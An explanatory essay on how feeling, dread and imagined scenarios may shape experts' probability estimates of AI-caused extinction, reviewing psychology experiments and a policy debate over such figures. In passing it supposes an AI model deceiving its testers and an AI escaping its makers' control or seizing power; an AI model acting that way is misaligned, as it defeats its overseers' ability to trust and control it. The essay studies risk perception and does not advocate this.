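# Affect, dread and imagery in expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk

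## What is an expert estimate of AI catastrophe, and how could feeling affect it?

An expert estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability a specialist gives that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Researchers, journalists and legislators often quote these estimates, sometimes calling them p(doom). Many come from a recurring survey of people who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% to "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

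To answer this question with a number, a respondent first has to judge how capable AI systems will become, and by when. This version of the question gives no date, though another version in the same survey sets a limit of 100 years. The respondent also has to decide what counts as disempowerment. A world in which machines run the economy and people live comfortably might qualify for one respondent and not for another. Finally, the respondent has to guess how companies and governments will react to early signs of trouble. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, points out that how hard advanced AI is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it "seem like fairly different questions", and worries that a single figure covering both can end up measuring mood.

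An expert estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability judgment, a belief about how likely an uncertain event is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people usually express such beliefs in phrases like "chances are" and only occasionally in numbers. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining the numbers. It can be as simple as a box on a survey form or as elaborate as a tournament in which participants argue for months and revise their figures. The event here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

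Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Scott Alexander explains in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that when well-calibrated people call things 20% likely, those things happen 20% of the time.

### How feeling enters a judgment

Affect is a quick feeling, before any deliberation, that something is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) illustrate this in *The affect heuristic* by asking readers to notice how fast a feeling arrives with the word "treasure". The affect heuristic is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is from that feeling. A shopper who is fond of a brand of sunscreen may assume it is safe and never read the label. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) write that people rely on this shortcut more when they have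 little capacity to deliberate, and less as they deliberate more.

Dread is the cluster of qualities that makes some hazards especially frightening. People cannot control these hazards, did not choose them, and expect them to kill, perhaps many at once. Passengers often dread a plane crash more than a car crash, although driving kills far more people per mile. An AI system that escaped its makers' control and caused human extinction would have all of these qualities.

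Availability is the tendency to judge an event likelier the more easily examples of it come to mind. For example, a man may estimate the risk of a heart attack at his age by recalling acquaintances who have had one. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, noted that ease of recall generally tracks real frequency, but that other factors also affect it and produce systematic errors.

Imagery means the mental pictures that a hazard calls up. Someone about to swim in the sea may picture a fin, and the picture may come from a film, a warning sign or an actual shark. These pictures affect judgment because they carry feelings. AI has never caused human extinction, so people have no instances to recall and can only draw on imagined ones.

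Emotions also differ in where they come from. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. Pity for the child is an integral emotion, a feeling caused by the thing the person is judging. The good mood from the weather is an incidental emotion, because its cause has nothing to do with the child. It can still change the size of the donation, since people easily mistake a mood for a reaction to whatever is in front of them. When an AI researcher estimates the risk of catastrophe, alarm from watching a model deceive its testers is an integral emotion, and gloom from a bad night's sleep is an incidental one.

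Integral emotion can help or hurt decisions. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of patients with injuries to a brain area that joins emotion to thought. These patients kept choosing a riskier financial option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that the choice was poor. They seem to have lacked a reasonable fear. The review also cites people who drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving is more dangerous.

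### Why this question leaves so much room

Feeling has less influence on an estimate when something else determines the answer, as accident tables do for an actuary. According to one model that Lerner and colleagues discuss, affect is most likely to influence judgment in complex and unanticipated situations. Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe fits that description very well.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's own judgment. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

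Estimating a probability by counting past events requires a reference class, the set of events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Car insurers have a good one, the accidents of similar drivers. Political forecasters have less clear ones. A country leaving the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals or forced currency changes. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that AI differs from the other cases in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

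Deduction requires a causal model that people accept. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts. They have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are less well supported than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address whether people could control such a system.

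That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which might still earn trust through a good track record. Weather forecasters can check each forecast the next day, but a forecast about the next century can't be checked until after the forecaster has died, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check it. Skill on other questions may not carry over to this one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts AI with COVID, where modellers could check their predictions against actual deaths.

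Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record is poor evidence of whether they overstate very rare risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. G overstates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously, but these make up only about 1% of the questions. On those, G's logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is worse by only about 0.01 on average. The average gap over all questions is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth, which is far smaller than the chance variation in scores. Telling F from G reliably would take on the order of 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome,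 it would take about 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion.

They conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks. That is too strong, because the huge numbers come partly from the set-up. Among only the cases where G said 1%, about 5 in every 1,000 would happen, rather than the 10 that G's figure implies, and a few thousand such cases would expose the error. The argument still holds for AI, because nobody has a few thousand events that resemble AI extinction.

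### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and object to them on grounds of both accuracy and legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that limits, say, the open release of AI models owes the public an explanation, and a probability alone is not enough. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they welcome forecasts of nearer events such as AI's effects on the labour market.

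People can also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her figure was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. In September 2026, when researchers' extinction odds reached a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described how 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab but sounds to everyone else like the odds of a plane crash announced before takeoff.

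Defenders of such estimates reply that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case. Molly Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, written while she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks, "by how much?" Someone who declines to name a probability still has a view of what is likely and acts on it, but other people can't compare that view with their own or see it change. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on February 24, 2022. The Metaculus forecast stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still printing flat predictions that there would be no invasion. Grace and colleagues similarly say of their own survey that the forecasts are unreliable,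 but "educated guesses are what we must all rely on".

The reply succeeds on its main point. A government that leaves AI alone is making a bet about the risk just as much as one that restricts it. But the Ukraine question was resolved in under three months, and success there is little evidence that forecasts for a century will be accurate. The need to guess also doesn't show that a surveyed probability is better than the guess an official would make without it. Psychology can't settle the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor, who would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and Hickman, who thinks a speculative case for a very large risk can matter more to a decision than a solid case for a tiny one.

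Narayanan and Kapoor say the published figures mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". They base this on the lack of any other foundation for the figures, and on the reasons forecasters wrote down in a 2022 tournament, which contained plenty of speculation and few quantitative models. This shows that feelings could have affected the estimates but not whether they did, which psychology can test.

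### What would show bias

An estimate is biased when it moves with something that carries no information about the risk. Probability theory makes this exact. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more often it occurs if a claim is true than if the claim is false, and the rule for updating is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a researcher's football team loses. The loss is as likely in a world heading for AI catastrophe as in any other, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the researcher's odds. If the researcher's estimate rises from 5% to 8% because of the loss, the increase of three percentage points is bias. An experimenter can test for this bias without knowing the true risk by randomly dividing comparable people into two groups, exposing one to something irrelevant, and comparing the groups' estimates.

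Tversky and Kahneman ran a classic version with no emotion in it. They told some people that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. When asked how likely an unknown member was to be an engineer, people correctly said 70% or 30%, depending on which mix they had been given. Then they read a description of a member called Dick, written to give no clue to his profession, and both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

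A failed test does not by itself show that feeling affected the estimate. The irrelevant factor must also work through an emotion, as when people read a sad newspaper story and then estimate deaths from unrelated causes. Incidental emotion suits the test well because its cause is irrelevant by definition. Integral emotion is harder to test. A researcher who watches a model deceive its testers gains both fear and evidence, so a higher estimate afterwards may be entirely reasonable. To isolate the feeling, an experimenter would have to keep the facts identical and vary only how frighteningly they are presented.

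Expert estimates can be biased in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons to expect inflated ones: AI attracts people who think it will change the world, and within the AI safety community a high figure can signal commitment. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong suffers an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% for a one-in-a-million risk loses almost nothing. In a footnote they grant that there are reasons for underestimates too, but set them aside because advocates of restriction are the ones citing high numbers. That may be fair in a dispute about who has to justify their position, but anyone who wants to know whether the estimates are right needs to consider both kinds of bias. A researcher who loves the work, has used AI tools every day without mishap and cannot recall a single AI disaster may feel safe,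 and so may underestimate the risk.

A wide spread of answers is weak evidence that emotion is at work, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Calm people can differ that much because they read the question differently, know different things or expect different responses from governments. When organisers put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event, the median was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this and the researchers' answers to a self-selected audience, altered wording, a different answer format and the two years of AI progress in between. Hickman reports that a follow-up study to the 2022 tournament traced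 much of the disagreement about AI to basic differences in worldview.

Agreement among estimates doesn't show that feeling is absent either, since a whole group can share a mood or a source. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the survey question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models were most likely echoing the same human writing, including published expert polls.

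## How do feelings and dread change the judged size of a risk?

In most research on feeling and risk, people rate how risky something is, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very". These ratings can reflect several judgments. Someone who calls nuclear power very risky may think that an accident is likely, that an accident would be terrible, or that the government should control the industry more tightly. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, while another kills one person every year. Both kill one person a year on average. Someone who rates the first as riskier may have all the numbers right but care more about avoiding a disaster that large.

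An expert estimate of AI catastrophe is supposed to be only a probability. So an experiment in which a feeling raises ratings of riskiness is relevant to these estimates only if the feeling changed what people expected to happen, and in many experiments that is unclear.

### One feeling behind two judgments

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes how the affect heuristic works. The word "pesticides" calls up images, perhaps a farmer in a mask or a basket of unblemished apples. Past experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each image, and together these feelings form an overall impression. People use this impression to judge how risky pesticides are, because that is easier than recalling injury statistics, and they use the same impression to judge how beneficial pesticides are. The heuristic therefore predicts that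 people will judge things they like to be safe and useful, and things they dislike to be dangerous and useless.

People tend to see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as the reverse. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) had people rate activities on scales such as good–bad and nice–awful. They found that the inverse link between judged risk and benefit was related to how strongly people liked or disliked an activity, and they attributed the link to this overall evaluation.

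Finucane and colleagues find the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit odd because they expect the two to rise together in the real world, if they are related at all. Societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain should mostly be useful. But the questionnaires often include banned things. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked people to rate 64 activities from 1 to 7. In one of their samples, cocaine averaged 6.2 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, shoplifting 5.4 and 1.5, and reading 1.4 and 6.1. People could reach these ratings without a mental shortcut, and an inverse link across such a list may be largely accurate.

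Comparing people's opinions of a single activity avoids this problem. If feeling drives both judgments, people who see more benefit in an activity should also see less risk in it. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey on unlawful file sharing, found such a link, with correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. (A correlation of −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 is no relationship.) Perceived benefit accounted for about 2% of the variation in perceived risk for music and 4% for e-books. By comparison, the correlation between average risk and benefit ratings across Skagerlund and colleagues' list of activities was about −0.85.

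The inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit could also arise without any feeling. People asked about an activity's risk may instead report whether it is worth doing overall, so a large benefit lowers their risk rating. Alhakami and Slovic's design could not rule this out. Skagerlund and colleagues tested a related worry, that people bring their two answers into line because they give them side by side. They randomly assigned 602 Swedish adults to rate only risk, only benefit, or both. After they excluded careless respondents, the correlation across activities was −0.86 for the separate groups and −0.85 for the group that rated both. The link therefore doesn't depend on people comparing their own answers. But people asked only about risk can still take the benefit into account, so the result doesn't rule out the possibility that they report an overall judgment.

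In a second study, with 41 students, Skagerlund and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's ratings of risk and benefit and compared it with their scores on several mental tests. One was the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The negative correlation between risk and benefit was weaker in students who did better on this test, and this relationship remained after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, with a correlation of 0.32. This fits the idea that people who check their first reaction rely less on feeling, but the sample is small and the researchers call the study exploratory.

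### Less time, and facts about only one side

Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling causes the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit. In the first, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 hazards for risk and for benefit. About half of them, chosen at random, had a time limit of 5.2 seconds per item. If people rely on feeling when they cannot deliberate, the time limit should strengthen the link.

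Time pressure strengthened the negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit, but the size of the effect depends on how the correlation is calculated. When students were compared with one another on each hazard, the average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The change was large for alcoholic drinks (−0.71 against 0.07) and modest for nuclear power (−0.30 against −0.07), and for mobile phones it was in the opposite direction. When hazards were compared with one another for each student, the average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that approached but did not reach statistical significance. When the ratings of each of the 23 hazards were averaged across students, the correlation was −0.80 under time pressure and −0.75 without it. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the link "increased greatly under time pressure",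 which is true only of the comparison between students.

Students without a time limit took an average of 127 seconds to rate the risks, or about five and a half seconds per hazard, while those with a limit took 101 seconds. The experiment therefore compares quick answers with slightly quicker ones and can't show how much feelings would still affect the ratings after an hour's thought. It also doesn't show that time pressure made hazards in general seem more dangerous, because a tighter link between risk and benefit raises the judged risk of disliked things and lowers it for liked ones.

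In the second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew. They asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. The students then read short texts and rated everything again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity and independence from imported oil, and left out safety. Such a text should lower risk ratings if people judge risk from an overall impression, but not change them if people judge it from facts about risk.

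The ratings mostly moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After reading that nuclear power was safe, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. Individual answers were less consistent, and the texts changed the judgment they targeted in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other judgment moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

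Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and a preregistered plan. On the 10-point scale, text about high benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on average. Text about high risks lowered judged benefit by 1.01 points, and text about low risks raised it by 0.74. But text about low benefits did not raise judged risk, which fell slightly, by 0.14 points, even though the text lowered judged benefit considerably, as intended. Finucane and colleagues had found a hint of this exception, as their low-benefit texts did not raise the judged risk of nuclear power or food preservatives.

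There is good evidence that people rate a technology as less risky after hearing its usefulness praised, but little evidence that they rate it as riskier after hearing its usefulness criticized. If the same holds for AI, enthusiasm about its benefits could plausibly lower risk estimates, while disappointment with the technology might not raise them much.

Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies, and Efendic and colleagues say that they replicated the link between the judgments, not its cause. They suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Readers could also draw sensible inferences from some of the texts. The one on the benefits of nuclear power said that it already supplies a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader might reason that such a large industry would be notorious by now if it were very dangerous. Efendic and colleagues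 also cite newer work in which prompting people to recall examples of a hazard changed their risk judgments more than prompting feelings about it did.

### Moods that have nothing to do with the risk

A stronger test uses incidental emotion. In the best-known example, *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper report of a tragic death, presented as a separate task, and then asked them to estimate how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. People who had read a tragic report gave higher estimates, and the increase was as large for unrelated causes as for similar ones. Johnson and Tversky had expected it to be largest for risks that resembled the one in the story. A made-up happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

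Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to the question of AI catastrophe, because people estimated how often things happen instead of how risky they seem. The lack of a similarity effect also counts against the idea that the report changed estimates by providing evidence or prompting memories. If it had reminded people of fires, for example, it should have raised their estimates for fires most. But Johnson and Tversky's participants were ordinary people guessing frequencies they had little reason to know, and someone with relevant knowledge might have changed their estimates less.

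Bad feelings seem to push risk estimates up, and good feelings seem to push them down. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that the kind of bad feeling also matters. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided gambles, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and accepted gambles. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner explain this by the beliefs that come with each emotion, which affect later judgments about unrelated matters. Fearful people feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel that they know what happened and can do something about it.

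In the first three of their four studies, with 75, 601 and 118 participants, Lerner and Keltner measured how fearful or angry people usually were. In one task, people chose between two responses to a disease outbreak, one certain to save some lives and the other a gamble that might save everyone or no one. In another, they judged their own chances of various good and bad events, such as a heart attack. Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger only in the fourth study, so only that study can show that the emotion caused the difference in judgments.

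Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated Lerner and Keltner's first three studies with 780 Americans, after a journal-style review had approved their plan. They found support for Lerner and Keltner's theory, the Appraisal-Tendency Framework, in general optimism and in optimism about good and ambiguous events, but not in gambles or optimism about bad events. Chambers (2024), who oversaw the review, titled the published recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

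In the raw correlations, more fearful people were clearly less optimistic (−0.39). Angrier people were also slightly less optimistic (−0.15), although the theory predicts that anger makes people more optimistic. Fearful people also tend to be angry (0.54), so a positive effect of anger can only appear once a statistical model separates the two emotions. Lu and colleagues tried to extend the theory to hope, which should resemble fear because hopeful people are also uncertain about what will happen, but they did not find the predicted pattern. They left out the fourth study, which bears most directly on cause and effect, so that part of the original work has not had the same check.

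Lu and colleagues, like the original studies, used a comparative scale. People rated their own chance of an event against the average chance for others of the same age and gender, from "very much less likely" to "very much more likely". Anger may make people feel that they will do better than others, which nobody could do in an extinction. The findings therefore may not mean that researchers who are afraid of AI give high estimates of its risk while those who are angry with AI companies give low ones.

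Evidence on everyday mood is also mixed. Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they were feeling, and found a somewhat stronger inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit among those in a better mood. But they cite a 2014 experiment by Daniel Västfjäll and others in which a bad mood strengthened the link. The two results may not conflict, because Efendic and colleagues had few unhappy participants and did not try to change anyone's mood.

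### When the outcome is frightening, the odds matter less

Feelings can also change how people use a probability once they have it. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one experiment, they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. Among people facing a $20 loss, the typical person would pay $1 to avoid the 1% chance and $18 to avoid the 99% chance, which is roughly sensible given average losses of $0.20 and $19.80. Among people facing a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid the 1% chance and $10 to avoid the 99% chance, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the price by less than half.

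Probability neglect, or insensitivity to probability in its milder form, means that people respond to the possibility of an emotional outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, use it to explain why people buy lottery tickets and insurance. Imagining a jackpot feels much the same whether the chance of winning is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and imagining a house fire also feels much the same at different odds. The researchers also use it to explain why public concern about nuclear power or tiny exposures to toxic chemicals persists after officials publish very low risk figures.

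Feeling may not fully explain the shock experiment. Almost anyone can see that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth about 20 cents, but a shock doesn't come as a number, so even a calm person would struggle to multiply it by 1%. Slovic and colleagues have a broader theory that a number influences a decision only if people can tell whether it is good or bad. In one of their experiments, people rated how attractive a bet was on a scale from 0 to 20. A bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 scored 9.4. Adding a 5-cent loss in the other 29 cases made the bet worse but raised its score to 14.9, because $9 looks like a lot next to 5 cents. In another experiment, a safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people at risk won more support than one that would save 150 people.

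In these examples the outcomes evoke little feeling, and people judge mainly by the probability or proportion, since they know that 98% is nearly everything. When an outcome evokes strong feelings, people give too little weight to differences in probability. An AI catastrophe is surely such an outcome, so a reader who is frightened by the idea may react almost the same way to an estimate of 1% as to one of 10%.

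Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock experiment shows an effect on people who are given an estimate, and it needn't mean that the estimate is wrong. They told participants the probabilities, and the participants had no reason to doubt them. The result may still matter to people who produce estimates, because someone who relies on feeling to choose between 1% and 10% will get little help if both feel equally dreadful. By that reasoning, strong feelings would make estimates erratic as well as high. Nobody has shown this for AI, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

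### The dimensions of dread

Researchers first studied dread because experts' measures of risk, such as deaths per year, did not explain what the public feared. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants also rated each one on nine other scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people have learned to live with it or dread it. This approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, contrast it with R. Duncan Luce's models of risk, which use possible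 outcomes and their probabilities.

The scales overlap. People who rate a hazard as catastrophic usually rate it as dreaded too. Factor analysis is a way of reducing such overlapping scales to a few underlying dimensions, or factors. With two factors, it approximates each rating as

rating of a hazard on a scale ≈ (a × hazard's score on factor 1) + (b × hazard's score on factor 2) + remainder.

The numbers a and b, called loadings, differ from scale to scale. If the scales for "catastrophic", "fatal" and "dreaded" all have a large a and a small b, they mostly measure the same thing, and researchers give factor 1 a name that fits them.

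In a larger study, 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes the two main factors from this line of work. The first, dread, combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, the unknown, covers hazards that are invisible and new, that scientists do not understand and whose harm is delayed. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it to be and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. Scores on the unknown factor mattered much less.

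The factors usually describe average ratings for each hazard, which hide disagreement among raters. Skagerlund and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.85 between average ratings of risk and benefit, but the typical correlation within one person's ratings was −0.50. Similarly, a strong link between a hazard's average dread and risk scores is little evidence that a person who dreads the hazard more than their neighbour does will also judge it riskier. An expert estimate is one person's judgment, so the relevant link is between an individual's dread and their own risk rating.

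The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread may follow from judged risk instead of causing it. For example, a person may dread a dam's failure because an engineer's report convinced them it was likely. A questionnaire would record high dread and high risk whichever came first, so correlations taken at a single time can't settle the order. The dread factor also includes ratings of how "catastrophic" and "fatal" a hazard is. These are beliefs about severity, which a person can hold without any feeling. If hazards that score high on this factor are also rated as riskier, part of the reason may be that both scales measure severity.

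Experiments on other feelings partly answer Sjöberg's objection. Johnson and Tversky changed people's mood and then saw their estimates change, so feeling can come before judged risk. But a sad mood is not dread of a particular hazard, and the influence may well run both ways. A person's dread of the dam could raise their estimate of how likely it is to fail, which could then deepen the dread.

The qualities grouped under dread are also less fixed than the classic studies implied. *Public health crisis as a stress test (2026)* examines surveys of the American public's views of COVID-19, the COVID-19 vaccines, mpox and the mpox vaccines, using nine of the traditional measures. For all four subjects, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences formed one factor, and being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists formed another. But for two of the four, lack of control, which Slovic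 had counted under dread, formed a third factor with involuntary exposure. Someone can, for example, be very afraid that a disease will kill millions and still think that catching it is largely up to them.

An AI system described in a questionnaire as able to escape control and kill everyone would presumably score high on dread, and also on the unknown factor because it would be new, hard to observe from outside and poorly understood by its makers. The word "AI" alone would be a much worse item, since it also covers spam filters and chess programs, and different people would be rating different things. The mpox and COVID-19 results suggest that researchers can't predict how a vaccine will fit the scales from how the disease fits them. Likewise, they may not be able to predict how AI will fit the scales from how nuclear power does.

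People may want a dreaded risk regulated more strictly without believing that it is likely. Slovic and colleagues report that people see activities associated with cancer as riskier, and as needing more regulation, than activities associated with accidents. People may reasonably want tighter rules on a danger that others impose on them than on an equally likely one that they choose. A skier, for example, may accept a steep slope but object to a factory upwind. The National Academies' guidance on risk communication likewise attributes part of the disagreement between laypeople and experts to their "solving different problems".

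The extinction question in AI surveys makes it especially hard to separate judgments of likelihood from dread and support for regulation. It fixes the severity and leaves out regulation, so respondents who dread extinction or want governments to act can express this only through their probability estimate. A respondent who answers 10% may believe extinction is that likely, or may think an answer of 1% would be taken as permission to continue AI development as before.

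## How does imagining a scenario change its judged probability?

Even a researcher who treats the extinction question purely as a request for a probability has no past cases to count. Most people would probably try to imagine a scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe and judge how plausible it is. Their estimate then depends partly on which scenarios come to mind, and how easily.

### Judging by what comes to mind

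Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated availability with a question about spelling. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these, 105 people chose the first position for a majority of the letters. All five letters are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there. People can think of words like "kitchen" faster than words like "lake", and they seem to treat that speed as a sign of frequency.

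Availability also affects judgments about things people have to construct in their minds. There are as many ways to choose a committee of eight from ten people as a committee of two (45 each), because choosing two people leaves out a group of eight. But a pair is easier to picture than a group of eight, and when Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees of a given size were possible, the estimates generally fell as the size rose.

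People also have to construct scenarios of human extinction caused by AI. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people make up stories that lead from the present to the event, and judge its likelihood by how plausible the stories are or how hard they are to produce. In their view, the event seems almost impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind, and one compelling story can make it seem probable. They also expected a story to make other stories harder to think of. They did not test these ideas, but supported them with everyday examples, such as a film about an accidental nuclear war that makes viewers think such a war is more likely.

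Kahneman and Tversky (1981) developed the idea further in *The Simulation Heuristic*. They proposed that people mentally simulate a situation and judge how likely an outcome is by how easily the simulation produces it. For example, someone wondering whether American forces will seize Saudi oilfields in the next decade starts from today's politics and looks for a path to that outcome. The seizure seems more likely if each event on the path follows naturally from the one before than if the path needs a coincidence.

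People overlook many possibilities when they imagine how events could unfold. Kahneman and Tversky gave 123 students a story about a man who died when a drugged driver hit his car at a crossing, and asked them to complete his family's thought, "If only...". Many students changed something unusual about the man's journey, such as his choice of a scenic route. None wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier.

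Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that the plausibility of a scenario depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. They also expected people to overrate outcomes that come about through dramatic turning points and underrate those that come about slowly. If they are right, a sudden seizure of power by an AI system should come to mind more readily than a gradual, irreversible handover of decisions, although either could count as an existential catastrophe. They noted that research on these hypotheses was lacking.

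### Experiments on imagined outcomes

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the outcome, which made no further difference.

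*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) reviews several similar results. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who were asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others only information about it. When a cable company later offered the service, about 47% of the first group and 20% of the second subscribed. However, subscribing shows what people wanted rather than what they thought would happen.

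Sherman and colleagues then tested what happens when an outcome is hard to imagine. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as low energy and muscle aches, and others read about vague or hidden ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined catching the illness with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. Students who tried to imagine catching it with the vague or hidden symptoms thought they were less likely to.

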